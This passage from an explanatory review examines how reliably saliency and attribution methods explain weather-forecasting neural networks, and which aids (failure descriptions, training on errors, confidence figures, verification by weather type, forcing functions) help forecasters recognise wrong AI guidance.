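The researchers trained a neural network on the maps until it explained more than 99% of the variation in new cases. They then compared its heatmaps with the true contributions. Integrated gradients and three other methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth, but the plain gradient's correlation was almost zero.

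The gradient did badly because it measures sensitivity, not contribution. Suppose a point's term rises to 5 when the water warms by one degree, then falls to 4 at two degrees. At two degrees the point adds 4 to the total, but its gradient is negative because further warming would reduce the total. A heatmap of gradients would correctly show the effect of more warming, but a reader who took it for a map of contributions would wrongly conclude that the point was lowering the total.

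Another method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. In one example, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction when the Atlantic had lowered it. With a storm model, an error like that could make evidence against a tornado look like evidence for one.

Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, which explained only 65% of the variation. Its heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.55 with the true contributions. For a linear model, the method they used gives each input's exact contribution to the prediction, so the maps were inaccurate because the regression had learned the system badly. Without knowing the true contributions, nobody could have told whether the poor maps came from the explanation method or the model.

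The figure of 0.8 is probably optimistic for severe storms, where ingredients work together. In the earlier toy model, with a tornado probability of 0.2*r* + 0.6*rc*, 0.24 of the 0.40 probability requires both rotation and instability. Integrated gradients splits that 0.24 equally between them, but the probability formula doesn't determine how to divide it. Real predictors are also often correlated, which can distort importance rankings.

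The 2022 paper extended the work to convolutional networks. One network classified images by whether circles or squares covered more area, and another counted atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, in simulated weather. Mamalakis and colleagues again found that some methods did not show whether an input raised or lowered the network's output, and they warned that careless use can give a distorted picture of how a network reaches its output.

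### Shortcuts nobody is looking for

A model can score well by learning a shortcut. An X-ray model, for example, may recognise a hospital's tag on the image instead of the patient's condition. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations expose such shortcuts when nobody suspects them.

Researchers trained networks to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could use the tag to estimate bone age. When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at an X-ray with the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. The heatmaps were poor at showing that a network relied on blur.

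If an X-ray had no tag, the heatmap could not highlight one. The researchers compared heatmaps of such X-rays from a flawed network and a sound one, on a scale where identical images score 1. For bone age, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers count as weak similarity by a rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but someone checking a model usually has no sound version to compare it with, and so would not know that its map should have looked different.

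When a tag was present, the heatmaps also tended to highlight it for networks that did not use it. If this happened with a false radar echo, a forecaster might reject a good forecast because the model seemed to depend on the echo.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave the flawed classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps seem to have made people hesitate, but not enough to reject the classifier. People who had been told about possible shortcuts also gave it a median of 3 when they saw the heatmaps.

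Only one group rejected the flawed classifier. They knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses. A forecaster could use a similar tool to check for a failure mode, but only one they already suspected.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. But a statistical score may reflect differences that a person looking at a heatmap would miss, so a good score would not mean that forecasters would notice the shortcut.

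### The ingredients of a severe-weather forecast

The case for attributions is stronger for Colorado State University's severe-weather guidance, CSU-MLP, which became operational at NOAA in spring 2024. It uses random forests trained on nine years of ensemble forecasts and storm reports. In *Insights from Machine Learning-Based Forecasts of Convective Hazards and Environments*, Mazurek (2025) applied an attribution method called tree interpreter to forecasts from 2021 and 2022 made two to four days ahead.

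For each location, the system uses 15 weather variables at 49 grid points and nine times of day, so tree interpreter calculates 6,615 contributions to each probability. These contributions follow the trees' own decision steps, so fidelity is less of a concern than with a heatmap of a deep network. But tree interpreter tends to give too much weight to the last branches of a tree.

The forests relied mostly on a few variables that forecasters also use, including instability, wind shear, precipitation and cloud-base height. Cloud-base height mattered more for tornadoes than for hail or wind, consistent with earlier research. Instability and moisture mattered more in the warm season, and wind more in the cool season. Overnight and morning hours contributed to the tornado forecasts in parts of the Deep South but not on the Plains, which matches the known difference in when tornadoes occur in the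 two regions.

The contributions also peaked in the late afternoon and evening, when severe storms are most common. Mazurek considers this remarkable because the training data contained no time stamps, but each predictor always held values for the same hour of the day. The forests could therefore learn that late-afternoon instability was a more useful predictor than morning instability.

These results make it unlikely that the forests rely mainly on absurd relationships. They are more convincing than a few selected heatmaps because they cover two years of forecasts and agree with several known patterns. But some of the physical interpretations came after the results. Hail contributions peaked later at night than hail reports did, and Mazurek suggests that people may underreport hail after dark, so the model may have learned the true timing. That could be right, since radar estimates also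 peak later in some places. But the comparison can hardly count against the model if a match with the reports is treated as evidence of sound physics and a mismatch as evidence of faulty reports.

Mazurek does not settle the cause of another odd result. In some areas, conditions at the start of the 24-hour forecast period often contributed to the probability, while conditions at the same time a day later did not. Possible causes include a real difference between conditions before and after storms, and an unknown artefact of the method.

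Reporting bias also creates a shortcut that this analysis could easily miss. The Mid-Atlantic has many people and trees, so it produces many reports of damaging wind, and the model often forecasts wind there. If the model has partly learned where people file reports, the map may still show contributions from moisture and instability, because those variables help to identify the region. The analysis left out the contributions of latitude, longitude and day of the year. The remaining contributions roughly add up to the forecast probability, so the direct effect of location is probably small, but the map would show any indirect effect through the weather variables as if it were physical.

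The contributions are of limited use for predicting failure. Mazurek separately grouped days by their patterns of instability and shear and found that the best and worst forecasts sometimes occurred in very similar conditions. Tree interpreter uses the same forecast inputs as the model, so two days with nearly the same inputs will generally have similar contributions, even if only one of the forecasts turns out well.

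### Using a contribution to correct a forecast

Mazurek proposes a practical use for the map when a forecaster already suspects an error in the underlying ensemble. For example, if the forecaster suspects that the ensemble has too much instability, and the contributions show that instability accounts for much of the tornado probability, the forecaster has a reason to trust that probability less.

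Deciding how much to lower the probability is harder. In the toy storm, with rotation of 0.8 and instability of 0.5, integrated gradients attributes 0.12 of the 0.40 probability to instability. A forecaster who expects no instability might subtract 0.12 and get 0.28. But the model's probability without instability is 0.16, because rotation also contributes less in stable air. Rerunning the model with corrected inputs would avoid this mistake, and a button that does this might be more useful than the list of contributions.

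*Can Ingredients-Based Forecasting Be Learned?*, the journal version of this work, concludes that the contributions make the system physically interpretable, but there appears to be no published feedback from forecasters on them.

### Sensitivity in learned global models

Developers of global models can compare a gradient map with sensitivities from a physics-based model, which are a better reference than a scientist's expectations. Physics-based modelling centres have long calculated these sensitivities with adjoint models, which work backwards through a simplified version of the equations to find how small changes in the starting state would affect a chosen part of the forecast. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can produce the same kind of map for a learned model. Higgs (2026) notes that gradient-based saliency analysis is closely related to adjoint sensitivity.

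Baño-Medina, Doyle and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* to study Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in February 2010. They calculated the gradient of a chosen forecast feature with respect to the initial weather conditions. The gradient is the right tool here because they were studying the feature's sensitivity to those conditions, not how much each input contributed to it.

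Studies of this kind find that learned models have large-scale sensitivity patterns similar to those of physics-based models but smooth out finer features. This is stronger evidence of physical soundness than a plausible heatmap, because the reference map comes from equations the learned model was never given. But agreement for one storm doesn't guarantee agreement for others, and two models with similar sensitivities can make the same mistake.

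Researchers can also calculate a saliency map for the forecast error. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) does this for Hurricane Ian, calculating how changes in the starting state would have affected the error 6 to 12 days later. The results suggest that placing the subtropical jet stream, a band of strong high-altitude wind, slightly further south at the start would have improved the forecast. Developers can investigate this, but moving the jet might only compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model. Forecasters could not have used the map as a warning, because calculating it requires knowing what the hurricane did.

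Realistic output does not establish that a model is sound either. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), researchers gave a learned global model random numbers instead of real weather. Within 84 hours its pressure maps had become spatially coherent, although some other variables took unphysical values. A forecaster who looked only at the pressure map would have seen little sign that the input was meaningless.

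Researchers can sometimes test the physics directly. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that simulated hurricanes often looked convincing but did not always satisfy gradient wind balance, especially near the centre. In a mature hurricane, the inward push of the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward effects of the rotating wind:

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + fv$$

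Here *p* is pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *v* the wind speed, ρ the air density and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. If the wind speed is 50 metres per second at 40 km from the centre of a tropical storm, the pressure there should change by about 0.7 hectopascals per kilometre. A model that produces half that change has a problem, even if its saliency map looks sensible.

### Three heatmaps from Korea

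The South Korean rainfall project had no reference map or equation to check its heatmaps against, so Kim and colleagues asked outside experts to interpret them. The team selected extreme rainfall cases from the summer of 2020, looking for attribution patterns that matched recognisable weather.

In a case with a monsoon front, the heatmap was brightest along the edge of the radar's range. The team attributed this to rain moving in from outside the area and concluded that the pattern could be considered an artefact. In a case with a large low-pressure system, the heatmap seemed to highlight scattered rain cells that were dying out as they moved against an advancing cold front. In another, it highlighted the area along the Taebaek Mountains where moist air from the seas on both sides of the peninsula was rising.

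The mountain case is weak evidence that the network captures the physics of the weather. Its only inputs were radar images, location and date, so it could not have detected moist air converging over the mountains. It might have learned that rain often persists at that location, or it might only have responded to rain that was already there. The team used integrated gradients, which tends to highlight strong echoes, so the map might have highlighted the mountains even if the network's weights had been random.

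Integrated gradients did best in the team's deletion test, which is somewhat reassuring. But as Mamalakis and colleagues point out, this kind of test only compares methods with each other. Removing some other set of areas might have hurt performance even more.

A greater problem is that no possible heatmap would have counted against the network. The experts had not said beforehand which areas a sound network's heatmap should highlight. The team treated patterns that matched known physics as support and called the others artefacts. Kim and colleagues themselves describe these interpretations as anecdotal. They show that experts can fit a physical account to some heatmaps, but they do not test whether the network is sound.

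The edge pattern may be the most useful of the three. If the network depends on the edge because rain is arriving from beyond it, a forecaster should expect the network to miss rain that is still outside the radar's range. The team called the pattern an artefact and so overlooked a possible failure mode.

Researchers could test experts' physical interpretations of heatmaps by asking them to mark the areas they expect to matter before seeing any heatmap. They could also show experts pairs of heatmaps for the same storm, one from the trained network and one from a network with random weights, and ask which came from the trained network. An expert who was only guessing would have about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs right. If experts could not do better than chance, their physical interpretations would be worth very little. This is a real risk, since laypeople gave even random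 heatmaps fairly good ratings in the age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues.

### What developers can do that forecasters can't

The same Korean project used attributions to find a probable weakness. Kim and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of 75 cases to see how much of the surrounding area the network used when it predicted rain at a given point. Its structure allowed it to use data from about 200 km in each direction, but in practice it used about 150 km.

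Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers 180 km in three hours, so rain due in three hours may still be outside the area the network uses. The team concluded that the network may be guessing from about three hours ahead. Its score for heavy rain did fall from 0.604 at one hour to 0.326 at three hours, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but rain is harder to predict further ahead with any model. Developers could test this by training a network that uses a larger area and checking whether the longer forecasts improve.

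Developers can do this because they have many cases, access to the model and time to run it again. They can compare the model's attributions with an adjoint, change an input, or scramble the weights to see whether the explanation changes. A false lead wastes some of their time. A forecaster on shift has only one saliency map for a storm that is still developing and can't check whether the map is faithful to the model, so a false lead could delay a warning.

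Developers could still pass on what they find as a short warning, such as "Be careful with this model's rain forecasts from three hours onwards", which forecasters could use without seeing a heatmap.

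## Which other aids help people recognise when AI advice is wrong?

Forecasters can learn when to doubt a model, without learning how it works, from a warning such as "Be careful with this model's rain forecasts from three hours onwards". Experiments in other fields suggest that such warnings can help people catch wrong advice, but only if they have another way to reach the right answer.

### Describing where a model fails

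*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) uses the term "behaviour description" for a statement of how a model performs on a particular kind of case, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Unlike saliency explanations, which concern why a model produced an output, behaviour descriptions cover what it tends to get wrong.

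The researchers tested the idea with 225 online workers, each of whom classified 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with behaviour descriptions. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of five items from one difficult group and 20% of five from another. The descriptions appeared only beside those ten difficult items and gave, for example, the AI's accuracy on that type of item or how often it confused two species.

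The description helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answer, because they could tell the birds apart once they knew to look for themselves.

With hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference on the items they applied to. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. But each review was either real or fake, so reversing every answer in the group where the AI was 20% accurate would have been right 80% of the time. Participants evidently did not work this out, so people may need instructions on how to act on an error rate.

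People with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate overall than unaided people on reviews and birds, but not significantly more accurate than people with the AI alone. On satellite images, where unaided people were already right about 90% of the time, neither aid improved overall accuracy. Much of the gain on reviews came from ordinary items, where people with descriptions seemed to follow the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the AI looked more reliable once its errors fell into a few predictable groups. That helps if the list of failure modes is complete, but forecasters may rely too much on the model in situations the list omits.

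The note in ProbSevere's quick guide about shallow storms and storms with little lightning is already a behaviour description. Forecasters ask for this kind of information, but none of the forecaster trials described earlier compared warnings issued with and without it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be short, cover only common or serious failures, and help people decide what to do. By that standard, the ProbSevere note could include the line "Judge these storms mainly from the radar."

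### Practising on a model's mistakes

Forecasters could also learn when a model tends to be wrong by working through past cases. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) tested this approach with 150 online workers who answered questions about short passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as films or football, and always wrong on others.

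Fifty of the workers first practised on nine questions. After each one they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two related examples, and wrote a rule for when to rely on the AI. In the test that followed, they could not see the AI's answer when they decided whether to hand each question to it.

The trained workers scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and untrained workers scored 57.6. This comparison is a little unfair to the training, because the untrained workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Half of the trained workers wrote the right rules, and they averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. The rules may have helped, or the workers who wrote them may have been more careful. Even these workers did not always follow their rules.

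In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people written rules for when to rely on an AI. Participants had to decide whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. An algorithm searched for groups of images on which people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they usually did, and a language model described each group in words. During training, participants tried an image from each group, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule for that group. They then repeated the images they had got wrong. Other participants saw recommendations on whether to rely on the AI beside its answers during the task.

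| What participants had | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| AI advice | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| AI advice after training | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| AI advice with live recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| AI advice after training, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 |

With about 50 people in each group, only the gain from training without live recommendations was statistically significant. Training made no difference on a second task, which used multiple-choice questions. Live recommendations without training seemed to lower accuracy on these questions from 75.0% to 69.8%, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They also added about six seconds per question. The AI was much better than people at this task, and its short explanations sometimes indicated uncertainty, so people may have had little to gain from training.

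Everyone in the traffic-light experiment, including the untrained group, had read a card listing the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. Yet the untrained group did no better with the card and the AI's advice than they did alone. If a weather service publishes a similar table of scores, forecasters may need to practise on real cases before they can apply it.

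This fits forecasters' wish to learn a model before the season. The trials described earlier did not compare forecasters who were trained on a model's errors with forecasters who were not.

Such training should probably include the model's successes too. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 577 people, participants used a diagram-drawing AI less after seeing it make more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If forecasters react similarly, a course that shows only the model's worst errors could lead them to ignore it even in weather it handles well.

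### Showing how confident the model is

A model can also give a confidence figure for each prediction, whereas a failure mode describes a group of cases. These figures are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, eight out of ten predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census details whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. These participants switched to the AI more often when its confidence was high, while those who didn't see its confidence switched about equally often at every level. The effect appeared even among participants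 who had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction.

In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each detail had contributed to the prediction, calculated with the same method as SHAP. How often they switched to the AI's prediction did not depend on its confidence. They could in principle have worked out the confidence from the chart, since the contributions for and against a high income nearly cancel when the AI is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the main reasons made sense. For example, marital status was a sensible reason for predicting a high income, and it could top the chart whether or not the AI was confident.

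Nine people are too few to show that explanations cannot help. The confidence figure didn't improve accuracy either, although people relied on the AI more selectively. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants 65%, and participants were less accurate at every confidence level. When the AI was unsure, the case was hard for people too, so rejecting its advice didn't make them more accurate. Giving some participants an important detail that their version of the AI lacked made no significant difference. A confidence figure could improve forecasts only if forecasters had evidence good enough to correct the model's errors, such as a spotter's report. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some ways of showing uncertainty helped people rely on language models appropriately and others did not.

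ProbSevere's probability is already a kind of confidence figure, but good calibration over all storms can hide errors for particular types of storm. Suppose the guidance gives 1,000 storms a 2% tornado probability and 20 of them produce tornadoes, so the forecast matches the overall rate. If 100 of those storms had little lightning and eight of them produced tornadoes, the rate was 8% for low-lightning storms and 1.3% for the other 900. A forecaster looking at a low-lightning storm would need the 8% figure, but couldn't get it from the 2% forecast or a good overall calibration score.

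### Verification by weather type

A weather service can find such differences by sorting past forecasts by type of weather and scoring each group separately. It can then show forecasters the record for the type they are facing. The earlier Korean prototype did this for five types of rainfall, but nobody measured whether it improved forecasters' decisions.

A record of how similar past forecasts turned out bears directly on whether the model is likely to be wrong because, unlike a heatmap, it is based on what happened. But a precise miss rate requires many cases. If a model missed heavy rain in three of ten past cases of one type, its true miss rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. With 30 misses in 100 cases, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%. The severe events that forecasters worry about most have the fewest cases. Developers can get more cases by using broader types, but a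 broad type may mix situations the model handles well with ones it handles badly.

The service also has to assign today's weather to the right type. If it mistakes an isolated thunderstorm for part of a monsoon front, forecasters will see an accurate record, but for monsoon fronts instead of isolated thunderstorms.

### Using a known failure mode on shift

Suppose verification has shown that a radar-based rainfall model's six-hour forecasts often miss heavy rain along monsoon fronts. When the model forecasts only light rain six hours ahead along one of these fronts, heavy rain follows 30% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A forecaster sees such a forecast for a river valley.

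Without the failure mode, the forecaster might treat heavy rain as very unlikely. With it, they start from 30% and look for evidence that the model did not have. The model uses only radar, so the forecaster checks a physics-based forecast for moist air flowing into the valley. In past cases of this kind, forecasts showed moist inflow in 60% of those that turned into heavy rain and 20% of those that did not. Finding it therefore triples the odds:

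$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.60}{0.20}=\frac{9}{7}$$

That is a probability of 56%. If there is no moist inflow, the same calculation halves the odds and gives 18%.

If missing heavy rain is three times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should alert people whenever the probability is above 25%. They would therefore alert the valley in the first case. In the second, they would wait and reassess when the model's shorter-range forecasts arrive, since these are usually more accurate.

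Few forecasters would do this arithmetic on shift, but they could remember that the model tends to miss heavy rain along these fronts and that moist inflow is a reason to override it. A warning that "six-hour forecasts are unreliable" would be much less useful, because the forecaster would not know whether to expect more or less rain than the model predicted. A heatmap might correctly show that the model had responded to a weak rain band to the west, but the forecaster would still need the 30% figure.

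### Looking up similar past cases

A forecaster may also want to see individual cases, especially when the weather doesn't fit a standard type. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, describe a system that finds similar cases for a Korean neural network that forecasts rainfall. The system compares cases by the network's internal representations, the numbers it computes between its input and its forecast, so two rain areas can match even if they look different on radar.

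When the forecaster selects a rain area, the system retrieves three similar ones from the past. Separate classifiers then list the five most likely rainfall mechanisms for each, such as a stationary front or rain brought to the east coast by easterly winds. The developers trained these classifiers on labels taken mostly from reports that Korea Meteorological Administration forecasters write after events. They chose to show three cases and five mechanisms after interviewing users.

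On average, 47% of the three retrieved cases had the right label, so a forecaster who opens all three should expect only one or two to share the mechanism of today's rain. The classifiers correctly judged whether a particular mechanism was present about 77% of the time. The search takes about 1.5 seconds. Kim and colleagues describe the display as ready to deploy on the agency's internal network, but they report no trial in which forecasters used it to make decisions.

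The system would be more useful for recognising errors if it showed the network's prediction for each past case beside the rain that followed. The developers list radar images and mechanisms among the display's components, but not those earlier predictions. Even with them, three cases are not much evidence. If the network fails in 40% of similar situations, all three retrieved cases will still be successes about one time in five. Similar cases can also persuade people, as the example reviews seem to have done in Lai and Tan's experiment.

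Kim and colleagues also used the classifiers to look for faults in the network and its data. The classifiers gave uncertain results for drizzle and other light rain, which the researchers attribute to the network's tendency to overestimate rainfall. The classifiers labelled the bright band, a layer of melting snow that produces misleadingly strong radar echoes, as convection with near certainty. The researchers suggest treating this near certainty as a possible sign of false echoes. But real convection could presumably produce it too, and a forecaster who didn't know about the problem would probably find the near certainty reassuring.

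Rare weather limits this approach as well. The developers required at least 20 labelled examples of each mechanism, which let them include 63 mechanisms. Requiring 50 examples would have reduced that to 43, and requiring only ten would have raised it to 82. The labels cover only rain over the Korean Peninsula, so the system has no cases of hail or snow to retrieve.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

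All these aids fail if a busy forecaster accepts the guidance without using them. Designers can try to prevent this by making people think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

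| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. But even with forcing, people were much less likely to be right about the meals the AI got wrong than people without the AI, and forcing did not significantly improve accuracy over all the meals. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell by about five points, from roughly 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile for forecasters depends on how much worse it is to miss a tornado than to issue a false alarm.

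Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they did best on the AI's wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted least. So a developer who chose a display based on forecasters' preferences could pick the one that protects them least from the model's errors. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the forcing designs. Forecasters may enjoy such work more than the average online worker does, but the experiment included no experts.

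The researchers did not report how long people took over each decision. A 30-second wait would be hard to justify for every storm on a busy shift, particularly with guidance that updates every two minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can lower performance. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. For example, when a storm is of a type the model often gets wrong, a forecast office might hide the tornado probability until the forecaster has entered their own estimate. None of the forecaster trials described earlier included such a step.

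### Failures that nobody has listed

Developers can set a warning or a pause to trigger for a particular storm only if they already know that the model tends to fail in that situation. A new model has little operational history, and an update can remove old failure modes and introduce new ones. Developers can rerun past storms through a new version and score it by weather type before release, but this will reveal little about storm types that are rare in the archive.

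Forecasters will notice some of the remaining failures first. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users could report failures and vote on each other's reports, so that developers could turn the common ones into new descriptions. A forecast office that had seen two shallow storms produce tornadoes despite low probabilities could find out whether other offices had seen the same. Developers would then have to check all similar storms, including those the model handled well, because people tend to remember and report dramatic misses.

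As the list of descriptions grows, alerts can appear so often that people begin to ignore them, which is why Cabrera and colleagues describe only common or serious failures. If one storm triggers notes about low lightning, distance from the radar and an unusual season, the forecaster has three more things to read before deciding whether to issue a warning.
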